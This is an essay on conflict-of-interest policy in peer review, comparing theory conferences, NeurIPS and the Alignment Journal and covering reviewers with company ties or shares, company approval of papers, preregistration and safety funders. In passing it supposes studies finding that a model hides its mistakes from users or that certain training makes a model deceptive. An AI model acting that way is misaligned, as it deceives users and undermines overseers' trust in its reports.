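For 2025, STACS, a European theory conference, advised authors who were unsure about declaring a reviewer with a positive bias to err "on the side of not declaring it", because the conference would also ask reviewers whether they could judge the paper fairly. It gave the same advice in 2024. The organizers may have wanted to avoid losing experts over trivial ties, but the advice relies largely on reviewers to disclose their own favoritism. STACS also shortened its window for collaborators from five years in 2024 to three in 2025. In both years, however, a collaborator only counted if they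 couldn't be objective, so the change matters less than it seems to.

Conferences with single-blind review, where reviewers see the authors' names, also use closed lists of conflict categories. ALGO, a European algorithms meeting, has single-blind review in 2026 and asks authors to declare conflicts from such a list.

### The stricter ACM and IACR policies

The ACM, the professional society that sponsors STOC, holds in its conflict-of-interest (COI) policy that a credible policy "cannot rely solely on individuals to make their own COI self-determinations" (ACM, 2019). A reviewer has a conflict if a reasonable observer would doubt their judgment. Two people who published a paper together in the past two years therefore have a conflict, even if both are sure they can be fair. The ACM also lists notable rivalry or animosity, potential financial gain, and the relationship between a funder and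 a recipient as conflicts.

The ACM also requires authors to disclose any support that might have influenced their work, for example in a footnote saying that one of them has received money from a company whose product the paper describes. If the chair discovers an undisclosed stake during review, the authors must disclose it or the chair may reject the paper. If someone discovers it after publication, the ACM may retract the paper.

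STOC authors accept all ACM publication policies when they submit, including the rule that they must tell reviewers if they work for a company whose product they write about. But STOC also tells them to leave their affiliations out of the paper, which conflicts with that disclosure. The two rules have rarely conflicted in theoretical computer science because its papers, such as those on shortest paths, usually aren't about a company's product.

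STOC says its list of conflicts combines the harassment initiative's suggestions with the ACM policy. The ACM requires conferences to get approval before they use a different policy, and it considers looser ones only for "extraordinary reasons".

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs conferences including Crypto and Eurocrypt, has a stricter version of the theory rules. Its policy (IACR, 2022) defines *automatic* conflicts, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. A reviewer has one with an author if either supervised the other's thesis, or if they shared an institution in the past two years, wrote two or more works together in the past three, or are immediate family. A reviewer also has an automatic conflict with a submission that substantially overlaps a paper they are writing. This rule addresses a temptation familiar to theorists, because a reviewer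 about to publish the same result could delay a rival by asking for revisions.

Under the IACR policy, both authors and committee members mark automatic conflicts, so one may catch a conflict the other forgot. A member with an automatic conflict can't see the paper or its reviews, comment on it, or vote to give it an award. Other possible conflicts, including financial interests and personal enmity, go to the chair, who decides how to treat them. The IACR may reject papers whose conflict information is incorrect or incomplete.

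The three policies treat the same reviewer quite differently:

| The reviewer | STOC 2026 | ACM | IACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised the author's doctorate 20 years ago | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| wrote one paper with the author last year | Only if the author doubts the reviewer's objectivity | Conflict | Not automatic |
| wrote two papers with the author last year | Only if the author doubts the reviewer's objectivity | Conflict | Conflict |
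| works for the same company on another continent | Conflict | Probably a conflict | Not automatic |
| is writing a paper with much the same result | Not listed | Conflict if it amounts to notable rivalry | Conflict |
| runs the grant program that pays the author | Not listed | Conflict | Chair decides |
| would gain financially from the paper's success | Not listed | Conflict | Chair decides |

Program chairs have long had trouble deciding whether distant colleagues have a conflict of interest. Aram Harrow, who chaired the program committee of the quantum information conference QIP in 2018, noted in *Semidefinite thoughts* (2018) that people at some large institutions almost never see their official colleagues. The IACR therefore counts colleagues as having an institutional conflict only if they work at the same campus or company site. This is reasonable if the concern is friendship, but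 it misses shared financial interests, since two employees on different continents may both own shares in their company.

Harrow had also seen everyone's conflict declarations and concluded that "people make a lot of mistakes". This supports the ACM's view of self-assessment, though Harrow still generally favored trusting the committee members' judgment and integrity.

### Papers by committee members

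Theory conferences used to ban committee members from submitting papers, as STOC, FOCS and SODA all did in 2009. The ban also affected members' coauthors, and one theorist complained that a paper with several authors could wait for years while they took turns on committees. Committees then had around twenty members, so the ban affected few papers in any one year. A ban on all 80 members of STOC's 2026 committee would keep out far more.

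The main theory conferences now let members other than the chairs submit, with slightly different safeguards:

| | STOC 2026 | FOCS 2026 | ITCS 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that authors declare | The six categories above | Nearly the same six, without joint funding | A declaration, with no categories in the call |
| Special rule for members' papers | Members with submissions can't make the final choice of best papers | Authors must flag the paper as a member's | "Utmost care" to avoid conflicts |

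FOCS also lets only its chairs see the conflict lists. According to Dulek and colleagues, committees often hold members' papers to a slightly stricter standard than other papers. That may reassure outsiders, but it's a little unfair to a student whose advisor has joined the committee.

STOC's rule on awards addresses a conflict of interest that ordinary recusal doesn't remove. A committee member who stays out of the discussion of their own paper still has an interest in how every competing paper is judged. STOC can name at most three best papers, so arguing against one rival could decide who wins. Members have much less incentive to do this in ordinary acceptance decisions, because unfairly getting one of hundreds of submissions rejected would barely improve their own paper's chances.

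The exception is when the committee directly compares two papers on the same topic. According to Dulek and colleagues, the committee may discuss very similar submissions together, without the members who have a conflict with any of them. A conference could also ban *cross-reviewing*, the ACM's term for reviewing papers on the same general topic as one's own submission. The ACM gives this ban as an example of a stricter rule.

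A small safety venue could hardly adopt that rule. ILIAD had its authors review one another's papers. With only a few dozen submissions, banning this would often have excluded the people who knew the topic best. A small venue could still copy STOC's rule on awards, because a prize committee needs only a few people who didn't submit.

### When every expert has a conflict

Theorists have resisted strict conflict rules, arguing that their field is too small for them. In *STOC PC Meeting*, Mitzenmacher (2009) described theory conferences as "loose" about conflicts. Committee members didn't review their students' papers, but they usually stayed in the room while the committee discussed a colleague's paper. At networking conferences, members with a conflict had to leave. People in each field were shocked when he told them about the other's custom.

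As chair of STOC 2009, Mitzenmacher asked committee members with conflicts to leave the room unless they had already reviewed the paper or the committee needed their expertise. This was his most controversial decision as chair, but most members who had an opinion supported it, mainly because people talk more freely when an author's friend isn't listening. Younger members tended to worry more about being overheard, and they had reason to, because authors at the time could often learn from committee members what had happened to their papers.

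One committee member, replying to the post anonymously, said they had voted for the policy but changed their mind because people from big institutions had spent too much time outside and the committee had lost their expertise. A former FOCS chair preferred to let conflicted members stay if they declared the conflict and kept quiet unless the others needed them. Someone else pointed out that the exits would undermine double-blind review, since the others could guess where a paper came from if everyone from MIT left.

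The ACM policy allows a person with a conflict to take part if the conflict is unavoidable, for example because a specialized community has few reviewers. That person must fully disclose the conflict to the people in charge and must not be directly responsible for the decision.

This would help in the three-reviewer example from the previous section, where a conflict meant that the monitoring proof went to reviewer B, who knew less about it. Suppose A is a recent coauthor of the proof's author, not a former supervisor. A could write a report, which the chair would mark as conflicted, and B could read it before making the recommendation. Mitzenmacher would not have extended this to an advisor, because he thought an advisor's expertise could never outweigh so close a tie.

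The provision works better for questions whose answers B can check. If A points to a gap in step four of the proof, or explains why an apparent gap is harmless, B can verify that. If A says that the paper will change how people think about monitoring, B mostly has to trust A, whose friendship with the author affects that judgment. An editor in a small field could therefore ask conflicted experts about correctness and earlier work, and ask somebody else about importance, even if that person knows the topic less well.

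### Evidence on bias in theory reviewing

Theory conferences traditionally showed reviewers the authors' names. Rasmus Pagh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian tried double-blind review when they chaired ALENEX 2018, a conference on the engineering of algorithms. Their trial restarted an old debate, according to the American Mathematical Society's blog.

Most of the evidence of bias came from other fields. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) found that at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, reviewers who could see authors' names were 1.76 times as likely to recommend papers by famous authors and 1.67 times as likely to recommend papers from top institutions. But under plausible conditions, the statistical test used in that study can detect bias at least half the time when none exists. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027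 submissions to ICLR and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the conference began hiding names in 2018. Papers rejected under the new system also had fewer citations than those rejected under the old one, which suggests that reviewers had become better at recognizing weak papers.

The best evidence from theoretical computer science is an experiment at ITCS 2023, where reviewers saw the authors' names only after submitting a review and could then change it. When they submitted their reviews, 67 percent of committee members and 54 percent of outside reviewers said they had no idea who the authors were (Shah 2023, *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*).

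Committee members could also read the other reviews once they had submitted their own, so Shah counted a member's review only if it was the first for that paper. That left 451 reviews, 361 of them by outside reviewers, who never saw the other reviews. Reviewers changed their overall score in 32 cases, or 7.1 percent. The changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.019).

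Some of those 32 changes probably had nothing to do with the names. Reviewers who already knew who wrote the paper learned nothing new from the names, yet they changed 5.5 percent of their scores. Reviewers who had no idea changed 7.5 percent, a difference of about five reviews.

Shah did find one weak effect: reviewers were slightly more likely to raise their self-rated expertise when the authors' institution seemed to confirm their verdict, for example when they had liked a paper and then learned it came from a highly ranked department. The p-value was 0.0265, meaning that chance alone would produce a relation this strong about one time in 38. That is slightly above the 0.025 threshold statisticians often use when a study runs two such tests, so the result could easily be an accident.

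These results are reassuring about the ITCS procedure but don't show that theorists are immune to prestige. Someone who has already written a review has to admit a change of mind to alter the score, whereas a reviewer who sees a famous name first may read the whole paper more kindly. The reviewers also knew that Shah would analyze their changes, and Shah couldn't see edits to the text of their reviews or the committee's discussions.

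The experiment measured the effect of prestige. Favoritism toward friends is harder to detect because an author's friends and collaborators are the people most likely to recognize a paper before the names appear. A fifth of committee members' reviews and a quarter of outside reviews came from people who said they knew the authors. If friendship had influenced these reviewers, it would already have affected their first score, and revealing the names later would not have changed it. Double-blind review therefore protects authors best against prejudiced strangers, and conferences need conflict rules to deal with reviewers who know the authors.

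In Shah's survey of 200 participants, most favored hiding names for at least part of the process. Among the 19 committee members who answered, however, 9 preferred not to hide them. Many respondents complained that it had been hard to avoid conflicts when choosing outside reviewers. Shah suggests three remedies:

- Software could check for shared papers and affiliations.
- A few volunteers who can see the names could approve each outside reviewer.
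- The conference could hide names from outside reviewers but not from the committee.

A safety venue with a few dozen papers could manage with one volunteer.

Another way to look for bias would be to compare the acceptance rate of committee members' papers with everyone else's, but one year's figures would show little. Suppose members submit 40 papers to a conference that accepts a quarter of all submissions, and favoritism raises their rate to 35 percent. The committee would accept about 14 of their papers instead of 10. Without favoritism, it would still accept 14 or more by chance about one year in ten. Committee members are also better researchers than the average author, so their papers should do well anyway. It would be fairer to compare the same people's acceptance rates in years when they were on the committee and years when they weren't.

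### Company researchers and company theorems

Theory conferences developed their conflict rules in a field where most authors and reviewers worked at universities, but their committees now include people from companies. Two of the 80 members of the STOC committee gave Google Research as their affiliation. The FOCS committee had members from Microsoft, Google and the research arm of the Japanese company NTT. At ITCS, 6 of the 53 members list a company, including the chair, Yuval Ishai, who works at both the Technion and Amazon's cloud business.

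STOC's affiliation category keeps a Google researcher from reviewing a Google paper, and machine learning conferences apply a similar rule automatically. But nothing on STOC's list of conflicts stops the same researcher from reviewing a theorem by OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors. The ACM's categories of rivalry and financial gain might prevent this if the reviewer or the chair thought to apply them.

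Rivalry between companies hardly matters when reviewers judge a theorem's correctness, because the rest of the committee can check the proof, but a reviewer's judgment of novelty is harder to verify. If a Google employee calls OpenAI's proof a routine extension of known work, the committee can't tell whether rivalry influenced the remark. The remark may be right, since OpenAI did fail to credit earlier work properly in the Yang–Mills case. The practical solution is to get a second opinion from someone who works for neither company. A theory committee can usually find such a person among its 80 members and their sub-referees.

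In the debate over Mitzenmacher's policy, one theorist argued for very few conflict rules because a program committee "is ephemeral and really cannot do much damage". The theorist said government grant panels needed strict rules because they handed out money. The argument was reasonable when a STOC acceptance mainly helped somebody get a job or a promotion, and it still holds for most theory papers. It is weaker when a company can use the acceptance to advertise a model.

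The rules fail more clearly when a paper includes a claim about AI as well as a theorem. FOCS requires authors to name any AI tool that materially affected the paper and the sections it influenced. ITCS has adopted much the same policy. But review is double-blind, so authors can't disclose that they work for the company that sells the tool.

If a paper reports that a model found the key lemma with almost no human help, reviewers can check the lemma but not the claim about human help, which is the one the model's maker has a stake in. The chair could follow ITCS 2023 by having reviewers score the theorem first, then telling them who employs the authors before they judge the claim about the model.

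## Papers from AI developers, and reviewers who work for them

Machine learning conferences receive far more papers from AI developers than theory conferences do, and have too many reviewers for a chair to check conflicts by hand. NeurIPS finds two kinds of reviewer conflict using the profiles that authors and reviewers keep on OpenReview.

A *domain conflict* is a tie to an institution. People enter their education and career history in their profile, and if an author and a reviewer both list Anthropic, the reviewer can't see the author's submissions. The same applies to area chairs and the senior area chairs above them. A *personal conflict* is a tie to a named person. Under its 2025 rules, NeurIPS counted family and close personal relationships, doctoral supervision, and current, frequent or recent collaboration. "Recent" meant within the past three years, and the software also used only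 the last three years of career history.

Career histories are public, but authors can disclose a sensitive personal conflict only to the program chairs. A researcher who left a company after a dispute could use this to keep a former manager away from a paper. If the chairs doubt such a conflict, they can ask a grievance committee to investigate it confidentially. Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), a smaller conference that also takes conflicts from OpenReview, offers authors the same option in its *Submission instructions*.

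### Who can review a developer's paper

Suppose a group of Anthropic employees submits a paper to NeurIPS. None of them has worked anywhere else in the past three years, and no reviewer has a personal conflict with any of them. Under the 2025 rules, the software would treat possible reviewers like this:

| The reviewer | Can they review the paper? |
|---|---|
| works at Anthropic | No |
| left Anthropic two years ago and sold all their shares | No |
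| left Anthropic four years ago and kept their shares | Yes |
| was an intern at Anthropic last summer | Usually |
| works at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Yes |
| never worked at Anthropic but owns shares in it | Yes |

The second and third rows seem reversed if the concern is money, but they make more sense if it is friendship, which probably fades over four years.

Interns can usually review papers from the company where they interned, because NeurIPS tells people to record internships as personal conflicts with the people they worked with and to use domain conflicts "judiciously". That is sensible for a student who spent one summer at Google, which employs thousands of researchers the student never met. It works less well when interns or fellows write the paper. If everyone who wrote a paper was on a short fellowship at a developer and listed only their mentors, the developer's other employees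 could review a paper about their own company's model.

Reviewers from rival developers are eligible less often than the table suggests, because developers hire from one another. If one of thirty authors worked at OpenAI two years ago, the software also blocks every reviewer who lists OpenAI. A paper with a long author list may lose the reviewers from several companies.

Domain conflicts also depend only on who wrote the paper, not on its subject. Suppose university researchers who have never worked at Anthropic report that Claude hides its mistakes from users. Anthropic's employees then have no domain conflict and can review the paper. NeurIPS lets authors declare a personal conflict outside its usual categories if it would seriously compromise the fairness of the review. But the authors would have to guess which Anthropic employees might get the paper and name each one, and NeurIPS may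 reject a paper without review if it finds that the authors declared false conflicts to influence the assignment.

A simpler remedy would be to add a field to the submission form for the companies whose products the paper evaluates. The software could then treat those companies' employees as having a domain conflict. This wouldn't weaken double-blind review, since the paper has to name the products anyway.

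### Former employees who own shares

NeurIPS's conflict rules don't mention shares. They leave out, for example, a former employee's stake in Anthropic, whose value anyone can now look up because the company is listed on the stock market. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the company went public on November 19 at $83 a share and that the price rose 17 percent on the first day.

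If NeurIPS's three-year rule still applied, a researcher who left Anthropic for a university at the start of November 2023 and kept 10,000 shares could review Anthropic's papers from the start of November 2026. By the evening of November 19, the shares would have been worth about $970,000, or $140,000 more than at the offer price. The conflict rules would not have required the researcher to tell anyone about them.

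It isn't obvious that the shares would bias the review. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, and one referee's opinion of one alignment paper will hardly change that. The paper is probably already online. So the researcher can't expect to make money from a generous score.

But people can be biased without expecting a profit. If most of someone's savings are in a company, they won't enjoy concluding that its safety research is careless. They may also think well of a place where they did good work and got rich. Owning shares is a rough sign of that attachment, and it's much easier to ask about. Shareholders may also be unable to sell, because employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months.

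A venue that asked about shares would need to say how many count. The most detailed rules are in *Ethics and Etiquette*, written for the 2025 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference. It requires authors to declare shares they own but exempts those held indirectly, for example through a diversified mutual fund. That exemption matters more once a developer is publicly traded, because nearly every reviewer may then own a little of it through a pension fund.

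The conference's organizers mention that many American universities ask faculty to report interests above $10,000 or 5 percent of a company. At $83 a share, 121 Anthropic shares would pass the first threshold. Five percent of the company would have been worth about $87 billion after the first day, so the second threshold would never matter. The organizers call any such figure arbitrary and suggest that authors declare whatever "could embarrass you" if it came out later, which may be the better test for AI researchers.

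Organizations that test AI models are already stricter about conflicts of interest than conferences are. Apollo Research, an evaluator, commits in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organization it is evaluating. Anthropic also wants its outside evaluators to own none of its shares. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, but it generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay market rates, so it has a commercial reason to want to be hired again even if none of its staff owns shares in them.

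An evaluator has a small team and knows which company it will be testing. A conference doesn't know in advance who will review what, but it could ask on the reviewer form whether reviewers directly own more than $10,000 of shares or options in any of these companies. OpenReview could treat a "yes" as a domain conflict and keep it private, as it already does with sensitive personal conflicts. Some reviewers would lie or forget, but most would probably answer honestly, since a "yes" would exclude them from reviewing only a few papers.

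### Anonymous authors with declared interests

Authors also have a stake in their papers, and the ACM's rule that they disclose it conflicts with double-blind review. This rarely matters at STOC, but FAccT, another ACM conference with anonymous review, gets many more papers about commercial AI systems.

Financial Cryptography and Data Security avoids the clash by having authors declare their interests only in the final version of an accepted paper. NeurIPS similarly has authors declare funding and competing interests in the acknowledgments, which its style file leaves out of the anonymous version. Readers therefore learn of an author's stake that the reviewers didn't know about when they approved the paper.

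The security conference's list of interests includes salaries, equipment, consulting fees, patents, and any role that a company had in designing the study, analyzing the data or deciding to publish. Employment counts if it is recent, current or "anticipated". Anticipated employment would cover a lot of doctoral students in AI safety, who may be writing about a model while they wait for a job offer from the company that makes it.

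Many conferences have no such list. In July 2024, a working group of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, advised conference organizers, among other things, to clarify their policies on financial conflicts of interest (Jean-Charles, 2024, *Best Practices for Conference Submission and Policy Review Whitepaper Teaser*).

Authors don't always follow disclosure rules. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied a neighboring field, where academics also study the products of a few large companies. About half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of these ties went undisclosed. The study also found undisclosed ties among the reviewers and editors who handled the papers. AI researchers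 move between universities and companies at least as freely, so a venue that relies on authors to remember their own ties will probably miss some.

Anonymizing a developer's paper often fails to hide which company it came from. If the authors measured activity inside Claude as it answered questions, they needed access to the model's internals, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If they trained a very large model from scratch, only a handful of companies could have paid for it. In either case, reviewers can guess the company without knowing which of its employees wrote the paper. That is close to ideal for a safety paper, because reviewers should consider the company's stake, rather than the authors' fame, when they check the claims.

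When anyone can buy access to a model, its use in a paper is a poor guide to whether the paper came from the model's developer. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers would have seen that it used Claude Opus 4.8, but a university group could have bought the same access. A reviewer who guesses wrong may distrust an independent team, or trust a company's paper as if it were independent.

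Venues could tell reviewers about the stake without naming the authors. An anonymous submission might include the sentence "At least one author works for the company that makes the model studied, and the company approved the manuscript." This reveals very little about the authors if the company has hundreds of researchers, but it nearly identifies them if the company is a startup with five, and the startup's founders might reasonably object.

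Reviewers of an experimental paper would need a sentence naming the authors' employer before they start reading, because knowing the employer helps them decide what to check. For example, if a developer reports that its own model resists manipulation better than a rival's, reviewers should check whether it put as much effort into setting up the rival's model as into setting up its own.

The Alignment Journal doesn't hide authors' names, because its founders think anonymity is hopeless now that nearly everyone posts preprints and language models can infer who wrote a text. But its reviewers don't see which authors own shares in an AI company, used to work there or are about to join, so the journal needs a disclosure form as much as NeurIPS does.

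### The Alignment Journal's boards

Employees of AI developers help run the Alignment Journal as well as write for it. It lists eight senior editors, who make the decisions about papers, and seven advisers, who normally don't. One senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. The journal's first advisers included Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna, both also at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman, who became an adviser later, works on OpenAI's safety team and is a professor at the University of Toronto.

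So four of the fifteen board members currently work for developers. Three other advisers used to work at OpenAI: Scott Aaronson (as a visiting researcher), Paul Christiano, and Geoffrey Irving. Irving also led a team at DeepMind. A ban on everyone who had ever worked at a developer would remove nearly half of the journal's board members, including several of the best-known people in the field.

The senior editors decide acceptances by consensus, which makes recusal more important than at STOC. A single editor has something close to a veto under consensus, while one member of an 80-person committee can do little to block a paper that everyone else likes. If Van Roy took part in a decision about a paper criticizing Google's models, the authors might well wonder whether the decision was fair, even if it was.

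In April 2026, the founders still listed the journal's conflict-of-interest policy as unsettled. When they later announced the full boards, the scope and the acceptance criteria, they added an *ombudsman* but no rule about when an editor or reviewer must step aside. They created the role so that an adviser without a conflict would hear complaints against the senior or managing editors.

Suppose the researchers who wrote the paper on Google's models complain about Van Roy. Hutter and Krakovna share his employer and Tsimerman works for a rival, so the journal would want one of the other four advisers to handle the complaint. It can do that if it appoints more than one ombudsman, from different employers, before the first complaint, because choosing one afterward would look suspicious.

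When asked what would happen if a developer funded the journal, one of the founders thought it would need at least a disclosure on every paper by the developer's employees and rules to keep the editor and reviewers impartial, which "would be a pain, and still suspect". But the employees have a stake in their papers whoever pays for the journal, so the disclosure would be useful even without the developer's funding.

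Board members' own research can also create conflicts of interest. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, one of the four papers under review in October, examines the limitations of 23 ways to keep control of a superintelligent AI. These include debate between AI systems, which Irving has worked on, and the assistance game, in which a machine has to learn what a person wants while helping them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a senior editor, is known for research on assistance games.

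Excluding everyone with a favorite method would leave nobody who understood the methods. Editors can at least choose reviewers from more than one side. For a chapter on debate, for example, they could ask one researcher who has developed the technique and another who has criticized it. The supporter would notice if the authors had misunderstood the method, and the critic would notice if the chapter was too favorable to it.

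While the journal has only a few papers, the editors could handle conflicts of interest by email. They already invite reviewers individually, so the invitation could ask where the person has worked in the past three years, whether they own shares in a company with a stake in the result, and whether they are writing a competing paper. A formal policy would mostly have to specify what happens when an answer reveals a conflict.

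### Whether developers' employees should review

The main reason to keep these reviewers is that they know things other people don't. Someone who trains large models can tell whether a reported effect is plausible, or whether the test questions probably leaked into the training data. University researchers can learn some of this from smaller models, but some problems may appear only in the largest ones, which few people outside the companies have trained.

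Reviewers who work for AI developers may also be able to check a result. If a paper reports that a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive, a reviewer at another developer could try that training on a model that outsiders can't use. This would be improper at a conference where submissions are confidential, but the Alignment Journal requires a public preprint, so its reviewers could do it if their employer agreed. They might then have trouble getting permission to report what they found.

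Confidentiality is also one of the main arguments against using reviewers who work for AI developers. A reviewer may know from unpublished work at their own company that a paper's central claim is wrong. If they can't say so, they have to either let the claim pass or give the paper a low score for a vague reason that the authors can't answer. The editor couldn't tell such a score from one given out of ordinary rivalry. At conferences with confidential submissions, a company's employee also gets to read a competitor's work before it is public.

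Rival developers can also share an interest in a paper's conclusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers, but all three hope that current methods can keep their models under control. If a paper from one of them supports that conclusion, reviewers from the other two have no domain conflict. The shared interest may make these reviewers more lenient, and there is no reason to expect that any harshness from rivalry would cancel this out.

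Capping their number on each paper would keep most of the benefit. In the assignment program described earlier, where x(r, p) is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p, this takes one more condition for every paper that evaluates a developer's model or safety method:

> the sum of x(r, p) over all reviewers r who work for a developer is at most 1

If at most one of a paper's three reviewers could work for a developer, the other two could challenge anything that sounded like a company's opinion. In a small field, this cap would sometimes exclude experts. If a paper has four suitable experts and three work for developers, only two of the four can review it, and the third reviewer has to be somebody who knows the topic less well. That person can still ask why the paper leaves out an obvious comparison.

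### Papers that a company has to approve

Even perfect reviewers see only the papers that authors submit. University researchers can usually publish what they like, but a company's employees normally need its permission. The Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference provides sample disclosures, including one by a fictional intern whose employer helped to collect and analyze the data and "approved this manuscript prior to publication". Few safety papers include a disclosure like this.

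In April 2025, the Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* described how this approval had changed at Google DeepMind. Current and former researchers said the company had made it harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said it was especially reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad compared with others. One said it had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on OpenAI.

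A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. According to the same report, DeepMind continued to publish hundreds of papers a year, but a company can publish that many and still hold back the ones that would embarrass it most.

In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar dispute at OpenAI in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. People close to the company said it had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, had told colleagues of a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research.

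In 2026 the argument moved from whole papers to parts of them, with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report.

These disputes are hard for outsiders to judge, because the company can nearly always give a legitimate reason. The best-known case is an exception because the paper was eventually published, so readers could judge it for themselves. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. The FAccT conference accepted it. FAccT's reviewers may have had lower standards than Google's, or Google may have applied a standard that had little to do with scholarship.

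Selective approval can mislead readers even if every published paper is correct. Suppose a developer's researchers finish 40 studies of its models. Half of them are flattering to the company, and managers approve those twice as often as the others:

| Result | Finished | Share approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 20 | 90 percent | 18 |
| Unflattering | 20 | 45 percent | 9 |

Suppose half of a company's studies have flattering results, but the company withholds enough of the others that two-thirds of its published papers are flattering. Reviewers can't notice this, because they judge each paper separately and nothing is wrong with any of them. Theory conferences hardly have this problem, because the theorems a company publishes are still true if it hides others.

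Authors could give reviewers some help by answering three questions at submission:

- Who outside the research team could have stopped the paper?
- Did they ask for any changes to the results or conclusions?
- Has the team finished related experiments that it hasn't published?

Some employees wouldn't be allowed to answer the third question. The editor could print this beside the paper, so that readers would know to treat its result as one of an unknown number of results.

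### Preregistration

Medicine deals with missing studies through *preregistration*. Researchers publicly record what they will test, and how, before they see any results. In a *registered report*, a journal accepts the paper based on the plan, so it can't later reject the paper for finding nothing interesting.

If the developer in the example had registered all 40 studies, readers would know that 13 were missing. They wouldn't know what those 13 had found, but they could work out the lowest and highest possible share of flattering studies. The share would be 45 percent (18 of 40) if all 13 were unflattering, and 78 percent (31 of 40) if all 13 were flattering. The true share, 50 percent, is near the bottom of that range, and the published papers alone would not have suggested a share that low.

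Preregistration also discourages researchers from choosing which results to report. Suppose a model lies in 30 percent of trials in the long run, and a team tests it with 100 trials. Chance alone will typically move the result up or down by about 4.6 percentage points. If the team runs the test five times, with small wording changes that have no effect, and reports only the lowest figure, that figure will average about 25 percent. A team that wants to warn people about the model can instead report the highest, which will average about 35 percent. A reviewer who sees only the reported run can't tell that the team selected it from five.

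When the Alignment Journal's founders announced it, a reader asked whether they would accept papers on the basis of their experimental setup. One founder thought this was probably a low priority, and compared it to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. The journal is mostly for conceptual work, which the founder expected to suffer less from publication bias than psychology or economics does. Another reader thought that such papers, called registered reports, could still be worthwhile for expensive computational experiments. This reader pointed out that people accuse researchers who promote AI's abilities of selectively reporting their successes, and safety researchers of selectively reporting the most alarming failures.

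The founder agreed that selective reporting was a real problem but objected to compulsory preregistration because it is cumbersome for exploratory research, in which people often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. The founder also argued that if one journal required it, authors could go to another that didn't.

The first objection is a good one, because a lot of safety research starts when somebody notices a model doing something strange, and nobody could have registered a plan to notice it. But a follow-up experiment to measure how often the behavior occurs is easy to register. The founder allowed for something like this, since they thought preregistration feasible for later-stage medical trials and for disputed questions that need one decisive experiment.

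Medical editors have already overcome the second objection. In 2004 a group of leading journals announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that hadn't been registered before the first patient enrolled, and researchers couldn't easily avoid all of them. Machine learning researchers would find it similarly hard to avoid NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together. They could easily avoid one small journal, but it could still mark registered papers without requiring registration.

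Developers could still avoid the rule by publishing on their own websites. They could also run an experiment privately, look at the result and then register the plan. This kind of cheating is difficult in medicine, because a trial leaves dated records with hospitals, patients and an ethics board. An experiment on a private model may leave records only on the company's own computers.

Registration would be easiest to start with tests of a new model before its release. The developer knows months ahead that it will run these tests, so it could register the list of tests, the number of trials and how it will count failures before it finishes training the model. An evaluator with inside access could confirm from the company's logs that nobody had run the tests before they were registered. If the safety report then left out a registered test, any reader could ask what had happened to it.

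## Funders whose grantees review one another

A venue that doesn't let developers' employees review a paper has to rely more on reviewers at universities and nonprofits, whose work is also funded by someone. In theoretical computer science, the funder is usually a government. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports much of American theory research, and the European Research Council and national agencies do the same elsewhere. Theorists with NSF grants routinely review each other's papers. If STOC treated a shared funding agency as a conflict of interest, its American committee members could review very few American papers.

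In theoretical computer science, it is mostly harmless for grantees of the same agency to review one another. The NSF asks outside researchers to judge proposals, and the panel changes from one competition to the next, so a theorist who harshly reviews another grantee's paper can't know who will judge their own next proposal. The agency also has nothing to gain if a particular shortest-path algorithm turns out to be fast.

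Safety research depends on fewer funders, and many of them have strong opinions about AI, which is often why they became funders.

### Where the money for safety research comes from

The most recent figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the grant platform Manifund updated on November 1. The shares below are calculated from the total for the thirteen funders in the list's main table.

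| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72 percent | $1 billion | 54 percent |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0 | $250 million | 13 percent |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11 percent | $200 million | 11 percent |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5 percent | $100 million | 5 percent |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | 6 percent | $64 million | 3 percent |
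| Eight others | $32 million | 6 percent | $238 million | 13 percent |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so its real share of AI safety funding this year is probably below 54 percent.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. SFF long had a single funder, Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. Moskovitz became its second funder in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million that its main round recommended. He also funds Lightcone Commons, a new fund among the eight others. These three sources are therefore not fully separate, and a researcher with grants from all of them would lose part of each if Moskovitz changed his mind about AI.

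The newcomer in second place, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

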